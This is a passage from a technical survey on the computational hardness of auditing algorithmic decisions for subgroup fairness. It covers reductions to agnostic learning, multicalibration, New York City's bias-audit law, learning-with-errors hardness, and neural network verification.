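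Weighting by size keeps the measure from depending on groups too small to measure, but it also permits large disparities for small groups. If an employer hires half of all applicants, no group's rate can differ from the overall rate by more than 0.5. Under a limit of γ = 0.01, the employer can therefore hire any share, including none, of a group that makes up less than 2 percent of applicants.

The class of groups has to be declared in advance because no imperfect classifier is fair to every possible set of people. It is always unfair to the set of people it got wrong. A natural class is the conjunctions, which combine attributes as the bank's groups did. With d yes-or-no attributes there are 3ᵈ of these, or 59,049 for 10 attributes and about 3.5 billion for 20. (Kearns and colleagues count 2ᵈ, which is correct if a group can require an attribute but never exclude it.)

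A computer can quickly calculate the values of all the groups defined by 20 attributes. The value of a group that ignores an attribute is the sum of the values of the group that requires it and the group that excludes it, so each new group takes one addition. At a trillion additions a second, 20 attributes take a few milliseconds and 40 take 20 weeks, but the bank's 60 would still take impractically long. The amount of data needed grows far more slowly. If the overall hiring rate is known, about 73,000 randomly chosen applicants are enough to estimate the values of all 59,049 groups to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, and about 128,000 are enough for all 3.5 billion.

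### Auditing as a learning problem

An auditor facing 60 attributes needs a method that finds the worst group without listing the rest. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding such a method is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, a standard problem in learning theory. The learner receives labelled examples. If some rule in a given class predicts the labels noticeably better than a coin flip, the learner must find a rule in that class that also beats a coin flip, though perhaps by less.

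Their theorem covers classifiers that accept half of all applicants, and for those the connection comes down to one identity. Treat a group g as a prediction that its members get hired and everyone else gets refused. Let s(g) be α(g) times g's hiring rate minus one half, which is the unfairness value with its sign. The prediction is right about the hired members and the refused non-members, so

accuracy of g = (α/2 + s) + ((1 − α)/2 + s) = 1/2 + 2s.

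For Black women, s = −0.125 and the accuracy is 25 percent. For the complementary group, everyone except Black women, s = +0.125 and the accuracy is 75 percent, because the prediction is wrong only about the 50 white men.

An auditor with a learner can therefore search for a mistreated group as follows.

1. Give the learner each applicant's protected attributes, with the employer's decision as the label.
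2. Run it again with the decisions reversed, in case the class contains a group but not its complement.
3. If some group has unfairness γ, one of the two runs contains a rule with accuracy 1/2 + 2γ, so the learner has to return a rule that beats a coin flip. By the identity, the group this rule defines has a nonzero unfairness value, which anyone can recompute.

The auditor never needs to see the other data the employer used, or even know that they exist.

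Learning also reduces to auditing. Someone who wants to predict any label, such as whether a tumour is malignant, can give an auditor a balanced set of examples and present the labels as an employer's decisions. If the auditor returns an unfair group, that group or its complement predicts the label better than chance. A fast auditor that never fails could therefore be used to learn any label just as reliably and quickly.

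If the employer accepts 90 percent of applicants, the rule "everyone gets hired" is 90 percent accurate but reveals no unfairness. The auditor can correct for this by weighting the examples so that acceptances and refusals have equal total weight. The false positive version of the measure works the same way but uses only people whose true outcome is negative.

Both reductions leave the people in the data unchanged, so a heuristic that learns well on a particular dataset can also audit decisions about the same people. If learning is provably hard on some dataset, auditing is hard there too.

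### How hard the learning problem is

*Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) proves that it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that labels 51 percent of examples correctly, even when some conjunction labels 99 percent of them correctly. A halfspace is the set of people whose weighted score exceeds a cutoff, and a conjunction is the set of people who meet every one of several conditions. Every conjunction is also a halfspace, because each condition can be worth one point and the cutoff can be set just below a full score. The result therefore shows that both classes are hard to audit.

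Bhattacharyya, Ghoshal and Saket (2017), in *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds*, proved a version with a yes-or-no answer, which the identity translates into a limit on audits. When an employer hires half of its applicants, the largest possible unfairness value is 0.25, reached by hiring everyone in one half of the population and nobody in the other. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time auditor can always distinguish an employer with a group at 0.24 from one with no group above 0.01, so even gross mistreatment is hard to find in the worst case.

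Kearns and colleagues drew on results like these to show that auditing is intractable for conjunctions, halfspaces and polynomial thresholds, which apply a cutoff to a polynomial in the attributes instead of a weighted sum. Only the hardness of polynomial thresholds had ever depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns coloring the points of a network when each link has a rule that determines the color at one end from the color at the other. If all the rules can hold at once, it is easy to find a solution by coloring one point and following the links. Khot conjectured that when they can't all hold, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where nearly all the rules can hold at once from networks where almost none can. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) explains that a proof would identify the best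 algorithm for every problem of satisfying as many constraints as possible.

*Hardness Results for Agnostically Learning Low-Degree Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2010) assumed the conjecture to prove its result for polynomials of any fixed degree, but needed only P ≠ NP for degree 2. In 2017, Bhattacharyya and colleagues proved the result for every fixed degree without the conjecture. Feldman and colleagues used the conjecture only to illustrate their argument, then gave a proof without it. So when OpenAI proved the conjecture in October 2026, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*, the 2010 argument became a second proof of an established result, and the list of classes that are hard to audit did not change.

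A more important gap in these theorems is that they apply only to auditors that must name a group from the declared class, such as a conjunction. They don't cover an auditor that may report any group, such as everyone a neural network flags. The evidence that this less restricted task is also hard depends on average-case or cryptographic assumptions, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe as considerably stronger than P ≠ NP. They say that replacing those with standard assumptions would take a major advance in complexity theory. One such assumption is the hardness of noisy parities, discussed in the previous section. Feldman and colleagues cite a proof by Kalai and colleagues that a method for agnostically learning halfspaces, even on uniformly random yes-or-no data, would also solve noisy parities.

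The extra freedom does help with conjunctions. Kalai and colleagues showed how to learn them agnostically in about 2^√d steps, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. That is far fewer than 3ᵈ, though it still grows faster than any polynomial in d.

An auditor can also benefit from assuming something about the data, such as that attributes follow a normal distribution. There has been little progress without such an assumption. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) reports that auditing has stagnated for exponentially large classes but progressed much further for classes small enough to enumerate.

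### Training a classifier against an auditor

Kearns and colleagues then trained classifiers that treat a large class of groups fairly. Their method assumes an oracle, a subroutine that solves a given problem perfectly, in this case finding the rule in a class that best fits a set of weighted examples.

The method is a game between a Learner and an Auditor. In each round, the Learner picks the classifier that minimizes prediction error plus accumulated penalties. The Auditor then looks for the group for which the Learner's classifiers most violate the fairness constraint, and adds a penalty for that violation. The method outputs a mixture, which decides each case with a classifier drawn at random from those the Learner has played. Given perfect oracles, the mixture's error is within a chosen tolerance ν of the lowest error any fair mixture can achieve, and its unfairness exceeds the permitted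 level by at most a constant times ν.

The running time is polynomial but still very long. The proof uses 4√n ln(2/δ)/ν⁴ rounds for n records and a failure probability set by δ. With 1,994 records, ν = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 66 billion rounds, each with many calls to the oracle. For their experiment, Kearns and colleagues switched to Fictitious Play, in which each player responds once per round to the average of the other's past moves. It is much faster per round, but it is proven to converge only in the limit. They also had to replace the oracles, which they acknowledge "do not exist in practice", with ordinary linear regression.

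The experiment used records of 1,994 US communities, each with 122 features. The task was to predict which communities were in the top 30 percent for violent crime, so a classifier that always predicted low crime would be wrong 30 percent of the time. The Auditor searched for groups of communities with unusual false positive rates, using halfspaces over 18 attributes, mostly measures of racial composition and income by race. Halfspaces can pick out about 7 × 10⁴³ different groups from 1,994 points with 18 coordinates, provided no 19 of the points lie on the same hyperplane.

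Most runs had nearly settled after 8,000 rounds. The resulting classifiers ranged from 12 percent error with an unfairness value of 0.025 to 21 percent error with no unfairness the Auditor could find. Even a value of 0.025 could mean a false positive rate 25 percentage points away from the average for a group whose low-crime members make up a tenth of all communities. Removing every violation the Auditor could find halved the classifier's advantage over always predicting low crime. All of these numbers come from the training records, which served as the whole population in the experiment, so they don't measure how the classifiers would treat other communities.

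### When a heuristic finds no mistreated group

The zero in that experiment is the largest violation that linear regression found, and the true maximum may be higher. The employer's table at the start of this section contains a violation that regression misses completely. The hiring rate is 50 percent for each race and each sex, so regressing the hiring decisions on race and sex gives both a coefficient of zero. The regression predicts a 50 percent chance for everyone and singles out no group. But a halfspace can pick out Black women by giving one point for being Black and one for being a woman, with a cutoff of two. They are therefore a group in the Auditor's class, with a value of 0.125. Checking all nine conjunctions of race and sex would find the violation.

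If the auditor added a variable for the product of race and sex, regression would find the group, but it would still miss a group defined by a parity of three attributes. So a failed search does not prove that no subgroup is mistreated, even if the heuristic has worked well on similar data.

An exact solver can do better if it finishes. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) searches for the most unfair conjunction or halfspace by solving a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers for these programs typically track the best solution so far and a proven limit on how good any solution could be, as in the proof for the Swedish tour. When the best solution reaches that limit, the auditor has the worst group in the dataset and a proof that no group in the class is worse.

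Even a complete search can miss harm to small groups, such as the bank's three refused applicants. If an employer refuses half of all applicants and every member of one group, the group needs at least five members for a test at the usual 5 percent level to detect the difference. If the employer refuses 90 percent of applicants overall, the group needs at least 29. If the auditor corrects for testing all 3.5 billion conjunctions of 20 attributes, the group needs at least 37 even at the 50 percent refusal rate. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) computes the lowest refusal rate that would count as evidence for each group size and overall rate.

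*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends reporting a group below the boundary as unresolved rather than as having passed the audit, together with its raw disparity, its size and the smallest effect the test could have detected. If someone suspects harm to a group that small, the paper recommends other kinds of evidence, such as the features the procedure uses and documented practice. In the GM case, one Black janitor was too small a sample for any statistical test to show much, but the company conceded a practice of keeping women off the St. Louis assembly line until May 1970, with some exceptions.

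### Multicalibration

Another weakness of statistical parity, for a lender, is that it requires equal approval rates even when the groups repay their loans at different rates. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, instead requires accurate scores. For every group in a declared class and every score the model gives, the average outcome among the group's members with that score must be close to the score.

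Suppose a bank assigns each of 1,000 applicants a 10 percent risk of default, and 100 of them do default. The score is accurate for the applicants as a whole, but 200 of them are self-employed women, of whom only 2 default. Their real risk was 1 percent, so the bank overcharged them. Multicalibration rules this out if the class of groups includes self-employed women, but it may not if the class contains only groups defined by a single attribute.

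Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, writes the requirement as

Σᵥ |E[h(X) · 1{p(X) = v} · (v − Y)]| ≤ ε for every h in the class.

Here p(X) is the score of a person with attributes X, Y is the outcome, v runs over the possible scores, and h(X) is +1 for members of a group and −1 for everyone else. The indicator 1{p(X) = v} restricts each term to people with score v.

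If a learner can go through the groups one by one, it needs on the order of 1/ε³ + d/ε² examples, where d, the VC dimension of the class, is the largest number of people the class can divide in every possible way. For halfspaces over 18 attributes, d is 19. If the class is too large to list, the learner needs an oracle for empirical risk minimization (ERM), the best-fit problem described above. Earlier oracle-based methods needed at least 1/ε⁷ examples. In October 2026 Okoroafor reduced this to d/ε³, up to logarithmic factors, and proved that no learner making only polynomially many oracle calls can do better when d is at least about 1/ε and at most polynomial in 1/ε.

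With ε = 0.01 and d = 100, and ignoring constants and logarithms, enumeration needs about 2 million examples and the oracle method needs 100 million. The oracle method uses 50 times as much data but avoids an infeasible computation. The lower bound applies to learners that access the class only through the oracle, so a learner that uses the structure of a particular class might need fewer examples.

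A regulator only wants to check a score that the bank has already built, but this can be harder than building a good one. Okoroafor proved that for some classes, no polynomial-time method can estimate a given score's multicalibration error, even to within a small constant factor, unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. This holds even when the oracle's problem can be solved in linear time.

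The difficulty comes from the absolute values in the sum. A group's scores may be too high at one value and too low at another, and both errors count. The oracle can find the worst group only after the regulator has guessed the direction of the error at every score value. Ten values give 1,024 combinations of directions, and a hundred give about 10³⁰. The measure of Kearns and colleagues uses a single average, so there are only two directions to check.

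The regulator can avoid this problem by setting a stricter standard. Swap multicalibration allows a different group at each score value, so the regulator can check each value separately with two oracle calls, or 200 calls for a hundred values. The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary one, so a score that passes the stricter check also passes the original. But for conjunctions and halfspaces, the oracle must solve the NP-hard learning problem described above, and the regulator loses the guarantee by using regression instead of the oracle.

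### New York City's short list

New York City's hiring law avoids the computational problem by naming very few groups. Mayuga (2025), then head of the agency that enforces the law, told the City Council in *Advocacy Testimony Impact of Automation Intro 1066* that Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit.

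The city's rules use two sexes, seven categories of race and ethnicity, and the 14 combinations of the two, making 23 groups. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. A spreadsheet can do this for every group in the class. Because the groups include Black women, an audit would catch the employer from the four-cell table.

All other groups, including those defined by age or disability, go unexamined. *Null Compliance* (2024) therefore calls the procedure a disparate impact study instead of using the law's own term, "bias audit". The auditor may also leave out any category with less than 2 percent of the data. An employer doesn't have to act on a bad result, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. Ignoring one could still be costly, because in December 2025 New York State added liability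 for discriminatory effects, even unintended ones, to its human rights law.

The law remains in force, but the city did little to enforce it in its first years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing inaccurate compliance reviews and problems handling complaints. That has begun to change. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), from late November, describes an agency with a larger budget, more technical staff and a new commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

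The city could make the list much longer before computation became an obstacle. Adding eight yes-or-no attributes, such as being over forty or having a disability, would produce about 157,000 groups, which a laptop could check in seconds. Employers would first have to collect those facts from applicants, and many of the groups would be tiny. Each applicant would belong to 1,024 groups, so at most 51,200 groups could contain at least 2 percent of applicants. Under the present rules, the auditor could leave out the rest, about two-thirds of the total.

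## An audit with a guarantee for normally distributed data

The hardness theorems of the previous section allow any mix of applicants. In *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024) studied the case where every feature follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution and the groups are halfspaces. If the cutoff on the weighted score has to be zero, a polynomial-time audit can find the worst-treated group to any chosen precision. If any cutoff is allowed, they proved strong limits on what a polynomial-time audit can guarantee, assuming that a standard cryptographic problem is hard.

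In this setting, each feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and is independent of the others. A bank whose features are correlated or on different scales can partly meet these conditions by recentring, rescaling and recombining them. These steps don't change which groups of people are halfspaces.

An auditor could instead give the problem to a mixed-integer solver, as in the previous section, and trust it when it finds no mistreated group. Hsu and colleagues object that these solvers get some of their speed from rounded arithmetic and complicated rules for discarding candidates, both of which can fail. A solver's report that no mistreated group exists is therefore not quite a proof. When Hsu and colleagues wrote, making solvers both fast and reliable when they report that no such group exists was still a research problem.

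### Why the general equivalence doesn't carry over

Kearns and colleagues showed that auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, where the learner only has to do better than random guessing. Boosting turns a weak learner that works on every distribution into a strong one. It runs the learner many times, each time giving more weight to the examples that earlier rules got wrong, and then combines the rules. A learner that works only on normal data may fail here, because the reweighted examples may no longer be normally distributed.

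Even the simple correction for unequal approval rates makes the data non-normal, so the learner's guarantee no longer applies. Suppose a bank approves only the 10 percent of applicants whose income is more than 1.28 standard deviations above average, and the auditor weights the examples so that approvals and refusals count equally. The average income in the weighted data rises by 0.78 standard deviations, and the density of applicants jumps ninefold at the bank's cutoff.

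Many learners for normal data also have a guarantee that is unsuitable for auditing, because it only limits their error to some constant times the lowest possible error. If the best rule is wrong 45 percent of the time, a bound of twice that allows an error of 90 percent, which is much worse than guessing. Audits often face this problem because a group can be badly treated even when membership predicts the bank's decisions only slightly better than chance.

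### Fixing the size of the group

Hsu and colleagues avoid reweighting by comparing only groups of the same size. Let p be the bank's overall approval rate, α the group's share of applicants, and Δ the number by which the group's approval rate falls short of p. Let A be the accuracy of the rule "members get approved and everyone else gets refused". Then

2αΔ = (1 − p)(1 − α) + pα − A.

The first two terms on the right add up to the accuracy the rule would have if membership were independent of approval. The unfairness value αΔ is half the difference between that accuracy and the rule's actual accuracy. For groups of a fixed size, the first two terms are constant, so unfairness is a linear function of accuracy, and the worst-treated group is the one whose rule is least accurate.

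Suppose the bank approves 90 percent of applicants. For a group containing half of them, the rule would be right 50 percent of the time by chance. If it is right only 44 percent of the time, then αΔ is 0.03 and Δ is 0.06, so the bank approves 84 percent of the group. Accuracy is hard to interpret unless the group's size is fixed. An accuracy of 58 percent means that the bank favours the group if it contains half the applicants, but chance alone would produce the same accuracy if it contains 60 percent of them.

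The auditor repeats the search for a series of group sizes. If a mistreated group's size falls between two of these, moving its cutoff slightly gives it one of the listed sizes and adds or removes only a few people. For groups containing between 10 and 90 percent of applicants, using 160 equal steps loses at most 0.01 of the unfairness value. At each size, the auditor runs the learner on both the real and the reversed decisions, as before.

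The audit requires a learner whose error exceeds the minimum by at most a fixed amount, such as one percentage point. The unfairness value is then off by at most the same amount. The audit places no restrictions on the bank's model, however complicated it is.

### Finding the worst-treated half

If the features are normally distributed and the cutoff is zero, every halfspace contains exactly half the population. The auditor therefore needs to consider groups of only one size, and the class contains no small groups. Examples of groups in the class are everyone older than average, everyone poorer than average, and everyone for whom some weighted combination of age, income and debt is above average.

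Diakonikolas and colleagues had already found a suitable learner in 2021. It works in three stages:

1. Fit a polynomial in the features to the bank's decisions. Its degree grows like 1/ε⁴, where ε is the precision.
2. Use the polynomial's derivatives to find the few directions in which it changes most. If some halfspace predicts the decisions well, a nearly equally good one depends only on these directions.
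3. Try a fine grid of halfspaces within those directions, measure the error of each on the data, and keep the best.

With high probability, the audit returns a half of the population whose approval rate differs from the overall rate by at most 2ε less than the largest such difference in the class. This makes it a polynomial-time approximation scheme. The time and the number of examples are bounded by d raised to a power polynomial in 1/ε, where d is the number of features. For any fixed ε, this bound is polynomial in d, but the exponent grows as ε shrinks.

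That power is enormous at any useful precision. The experiment on US communities used 18 features. With that many features and ε = 0.1, which locates the largest difference to within 20 percentage points, the polynomial has degree 10,000 and about 1.6 × 10⁵⁶ coefficients if the hidden constant is 1. A sample of 2,000 people is roughly large enough for this precision, and a halfspace with a cutoff of zero can split 2,000 people in about 7 × 10⁴¹ ways, so exhaustive search would be faster but still infeasible. The scheme is faster when there are many features, because the exponent for exhaustive search grows with the number of features and the scheme's does not. So far, the scheme is useful as a proof that a guarantee is possible without listing every group.

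### Learning with errors

The limits on audits depend on a problem called learning with errors, which Oded Regev introduced. Someone picks a list of secret numbers and publishes many weighted sums of them, each with a little random noise added. All arithmetic is modulo some number q, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by q. In this example q is 13 and the secret is (4, 7):

| Published weights | Weighted sum of the secret | Remainder mod 13 | Noise | Published result |
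|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 | 43 | 4 | +1 | 5 |
| 6, 1 | 31 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 3, 9 | 75 | 10 | −1 | 9 |
| 11, 4 | 72 | 7 | +1 | 8 |

A solver sees only the first and last columns and must decide whether a secret produced the results or they are random numbers. The noisy parities discussed earlier are the same problem with q = 2. In both cases, ordinary algebra would recover the secret without noise, but with noise the errors combine until they hide the answer.

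This example is easy to solve because there are only 169 possible secrets. A wrong secret comes within 1 of a given result with probability 3/13, so the chance that any wrong secret fits all ten rows is less than 1 in 10,000. If the secret had 500 numbers, there would be about 10⁵⁵⁷ possible secrets, and nobody knows a fast way to find the right one.

The evidence for hardness is unusually good for an average-case assumption. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* recounts Regev's proof that a fast method for typical instances of learning with errors would give a fast quantum algorithm for estimating the shortest distance between points in any lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions), even the hardest ones. Chris Peikert later gave a version of the argument that doesn't need a quantum computer. The fastest known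 algorithm for the lattice problem takes exponential time.

### A bank that approves in stripes

Hsu and colleagues turn this problem into an audit. They start from a continuous version, which Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan proved in 2022 to be as hard as the original. In this version, the weights are an applicant's normally distributed features, and the secret is a direction, which is a way of weighting those features into a score. The published result is the score plus a little noise, modulo a small width T.

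The bank approves an applicant if the published result is in the lower half of the range from 0 to T, and refuses otherwise.

If the results are random numbers, each decision is a coin flip and every group has the same approval rate. If they come from a secret direction, the decisions alternate with the score. With T = 0.3, the bank approves scores from 0 to 0.15, refuses those from 0.15 to 0.30, and repeats this pattern every 0.30 on both sides of zero. Since more people have scores near zero than far from it, and the bank approves those just above zero, it approves about 53 percent of people with positive scores and 47 percent of those with negative scores. An auditor who can reliably find such a difference can tell the two cases apart, and so can solve learning with errors. An auditor who only says whether an unfairly treated group exists can do the same, so dropping the requirement to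 name the group doesn't make the audit easier.

Ordinary statistics would not detect these stripes. In the example with T = 0.3, the correlation between an applicant's score in the secret direction and the decision is about 10⁻⁹⁴ before any noise, even though approval rates in the two halves differ by 6 percentage points. An auditor who regressed decisions on the features would find nothing, no matter how many applicants the data included.

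The 2024 proof replaces the two halves with two overlapping groups, people with scores above T/6 and people with scores below T/3. Everyone belongs to at least one group, and those who belong to both are in a stripe where the bank approves almost everybody. Adding up the approvals in the two groups counts that stripe twice, so the total is higher than expected from the groups' sizes, and at least one group must have an unusually high approval rate. But these groups have nonzero cutoffs, so the proof left open whether groups with a cutoff of zero were also hard to audit.

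In April 2026, Huang and Juba closed that gap in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* by directly calculating the difference between the two halves. The limits therefore apply even to the class for which the approximation scheme works.

The scheme's guarantee is consistent with the theorem because the hidden differences shrink as features are added. The proof needs narrow stripes. If T is 1/log d, the approval rates of the two halves differ by about 4 points with 100 features and 2 points with 10,000. The proof's constants would make these differences even smaller. At any fixed precision, the guarantee allows the scheme to miss them once there are enough features. The theorem rules out a polynomial-time audit that always comes within 1/(log d)^(1/2 + c) of the largest unfairness value, for any constant c > 0. It also rules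 out one that always finds a group with at least a given fraction of the largest value, even a fraction as small as 1/d¹⁰. The first limit is close to the best possible, because known learners achieve an error of about 1/√(log d) in slightly more than polynomial time.

So when Hsu and colleagues say that no efficient audit offers a nontrivial guarantee for halfspaces with arbitrary cutoffs, they mean a guarantee that also covers small effects. The theorem doesn't apply to a bank that approves 80 percent of a group defined by such a halfspace and 20 percent of everyone else. Hsu and colleagues had no learner precise enough to build an audit for that case, but they didn't prove that none exists.

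The theorem also assumes that the auditor sees a random sample of applicants and can't choose them. An auditor who could submit invented applications would find the stripes easily. If the auditor raises one feature and keeps the others fixed, the decision flips at regular intervals, and the auditor can work out from the interval how much weight the secret direction gives that feature. With T = 0.3 and a weight of 0.5, the decision flips every 0.3 standard deviations. Repeating this for each feature, and for a few pairs to get the signs, recovers the whole direction. An auditor who could read the bank's code might find the weights there. Better access would remove this obstacle, but more records of past decisions would not.

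### Checking the assumption from the data

An auditor who wrongly assumes that the data are normal may clear a bank that should have failed the audit. Testable learning, which Ronitt Rubinfeld and Arsen Vasilyan introduced in 2023, adds a test that the data must pass first. The test must accept normal data with high probability, which rules out a test that is safe only because it rejects everything. Whenever the test accepts a dataset, the learner's guarantee must also hold whatever distribution the data came from, as a certificate requires.

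No sample can prove that data are exactly normal, but the learner can work without exact normality. It depends on the data only through moments, which are averages of products of features. For independent normal features x and y, the average of x is 0, of x² is 1, of x⁴ is 3, and of x²y² is 1. A polynomial of high enough degree closely approximates any halfspace, so the learner works as well on data with the right moments up to that degree as it does on normal data. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's test compares the moments up to a degree of about 1/ε⁴ with their normal values. Hsu and colleagues point out that their learner already estimates moments of that degree, so the test doesn't increase the order of the running time.

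Suppose the data pass with ε = 0.1, and the worst half that the audit finds has an approval rate 3 points from the overall rate. The auditor can then certify, at the chosen level of confidence, that no half in the class is more than 23 points from the overall rate.

The bank's 60 yes-or-no facts would fail the test almost immediately. If a fact is true of half the applicants and the auditor codes it as 1 or −1, its fourth power is always 1, whereas the fourth power of a standard normal variable averages 3. A fact that is true of 21 percent of applicants has the right fourth moment after rescaling, but its third moment is 1.4 instead of 0. No yes-or-no feature matches the normal distribution on both moments. Race, sex and many of the other attributes protected by discrimination law are categories, so the guarantee doesn't cover the groups that auditors most often have to examine. Black women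 in the hiring example also make up a quarter of the applicants, not half.

Continuous features have a better chance of meeting the normality assumption. Incomes are skewed, but an auditor can replace each income with its rank and convert the ranks to a normal scale. This changes which groups the audit examines, since a cutoff on a weighted sum of converted ranks isn't a cutoff on a weighted sum of dollars. It also makes each feature normal separately, but not necessarily the features jointly. If people with unusual incomes, high or low, tend to have unusual debts, high or low, the average of x²y² for converted income x and converted debt y will be above 1 even if x and y are uncorrelated. It would be exactly 1 if they were uncorrelated and jointly normal.

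Even for suitable data, the test takes too much computation at useful precisions. An auditor with 100 features could easily compute all 4.6 million moments up to degree four. But if the hidden constant is 1, degree four corresponds to ε = 0.7. A certificate at that precision would be uninformative, because no half of a population can have an approval rate more than 0.5 from the overall rate.

Some later work makes weaker assumptions but has a narrower aim. In 2025, Huang and Juba published two methods for finding a half of the population in which nearly everyone gets the same result, such as a refusal. If the data are normal and some half has only 1 percent exceptions, the first method finds a half with roughly 10 percent, ignoring constants and logarithms. The second allows a broader family of distributions, but the half it finds may have roughly 32 percent exceptions. These methods could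 expose a bank that refuses almost everyone on one side of a line, but not one that treats the two sides slightly differently. Hsu and colleagues hoped for progress on conjunctions, which they consider more natural groups to audit. Conjunctions might also be easier than halfspaces because they are less expressive.

### The lattice results of 2026

The proof of the limits on these audits assumes that there is no fast method for learning with errors. Several results in 2026 seemed to threaten that assumption, including Daniel Simon's claim of a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems. In August, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved that the algorithm can't work and that no repair to Simon's analysis would fix it, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026).

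On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results from an unreleased Claude model. One paper gives a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems, including variants of learning with errors called Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. In the original learning with errors problem, each row of weights is random and independent of the others. In Ring-LWE one row determines several more, which makes encryption faster and keys smaller. With two secret numbers and q = 13, for example, the row (2, 5) might always come with (8, 2), which is the first row with its entries swapped and the sign of the 5 reversed, since −5 and 8 are the same modulo 13. Module-LWE builds its rows from several such blocks.

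The algorithm's running time is quasi-polynomial in the block size, so it grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. At the sizes in use, it is much slower than older attacks. According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of independent cryptographers, concluded that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations wouldn't come close to breaking the smallest versions of the two US encryption and signature standards that rely on structured lattices. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who helped prove the result on continuous learning with errors, said in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the attack would matter only in a world with quantum computers at least as large as the Earth.

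The auditing theorem uses the unstructured kind. In Hsu and colleagues' definition of learning with errors, every row is drawn independently and uniformly, so the rows have no relations that an attack could use. Anthropic found no new attack on unstructured lattices, and The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the other three papers increased the company's confidence in these lattices. The November results therefore leave the theorem's assumption intact and, if anything, slightly better supported. Even a quantum attack on the unstructured problem wouldn't help an auditor with an ordinary computer.

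Attacks that run on ordinary computers would be more relevant. IT-Administrator mentions recent ones on structured lattices, which build on OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis and take slightly less than exponential time. Extending them to unstructured lattices wouldn't necessarily undermine the theorem, which assumes that no algorithm solves learning with errors in time 2^(d^c) for any constant c below 1. The exponent in OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm grows slightly more slowly than n, but it eventually exceeds n^c for every constant c below 1, even 0.99. An attack on learning with errors with the same kind of exponent would be a serious advance, but too slow to contradict the assumption.

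In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses they discussed pose no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings. Until more becomes public, outsiders can't determine whether any of the weaknesses affects unstructured learning with errors, so the statement is not yet a reason to raise or lower confidence in the auditing theorem.

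## Proving that a neural network obeys a rule on every input

The audits in the last two sections used records of decisions. An auditor who can read a network's parameters can try to prove something stronger, that the network obeys a rule on every possible input, including applicants the bank has never seen. Researchers call this neural network verification. It doesn't use a sample, so the result doesn't depend on sample size or on how applicants are distributed, but the amount of computation it requires is an obstacle.

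A ReLU unit outputs zero unless its total input is positive, so every unit is either on or off at any given input. If the auditor fixes which units are on, the network reduces to a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The network is therefore piecewise linear, with one piece for each on/off pattern that some input can produce. On a single piece, the auditor can quickly check whether the output can exceed a limit by solving a linear program.

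The number of pieces makes this difficult. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes networks with five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLU units from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. The 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Five inputs can't produce most of these patterns, but the standard counting argument still gives an upper bound of about 10³⁸ pieces.

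### A logical formula as a network

The earlier reduction from 3-SAT to monotonicity used a network that counts how many clauses of a formula hold. Wurm builds it from ReLU units as follows.

1. Give each variable an input z, where 1 means true and 0 means false. Two units produce a "true" signal, 2·ReLU(z − ½) − 2·ReLU(z − 1), which is 0 up to z = ½ and climbs to 1 at z = 1. Two more produce a "false" signal, which is 1 at z = 0 and falls to 0 at z = ½.
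2. For each clause, add the signals that would make it true and cap the total at 1. This takes two units.
3. Add up the clauses in a final unit.

Take the formula with the clauses "a or b", "a or not b" and "not a or b". Its network has 15 units and gives these values:

| a | b | "a or b" | "a or not b" | "not a or b" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
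| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule "the output stays below 3" fails at a = b = 1, the only assignment that makes the formula true, so a verifier that finds this violation has solved the formula. If the formula also contained "not a or not b", every assignment would make exactly one clause false, so the output would never exceed 3. Proving "the output stays below 4" would then prove that the formula has no solution. Formulas with two-part clauses are easy to solve, but the same construction works for three-part clauses, where the problem is NP-complete.

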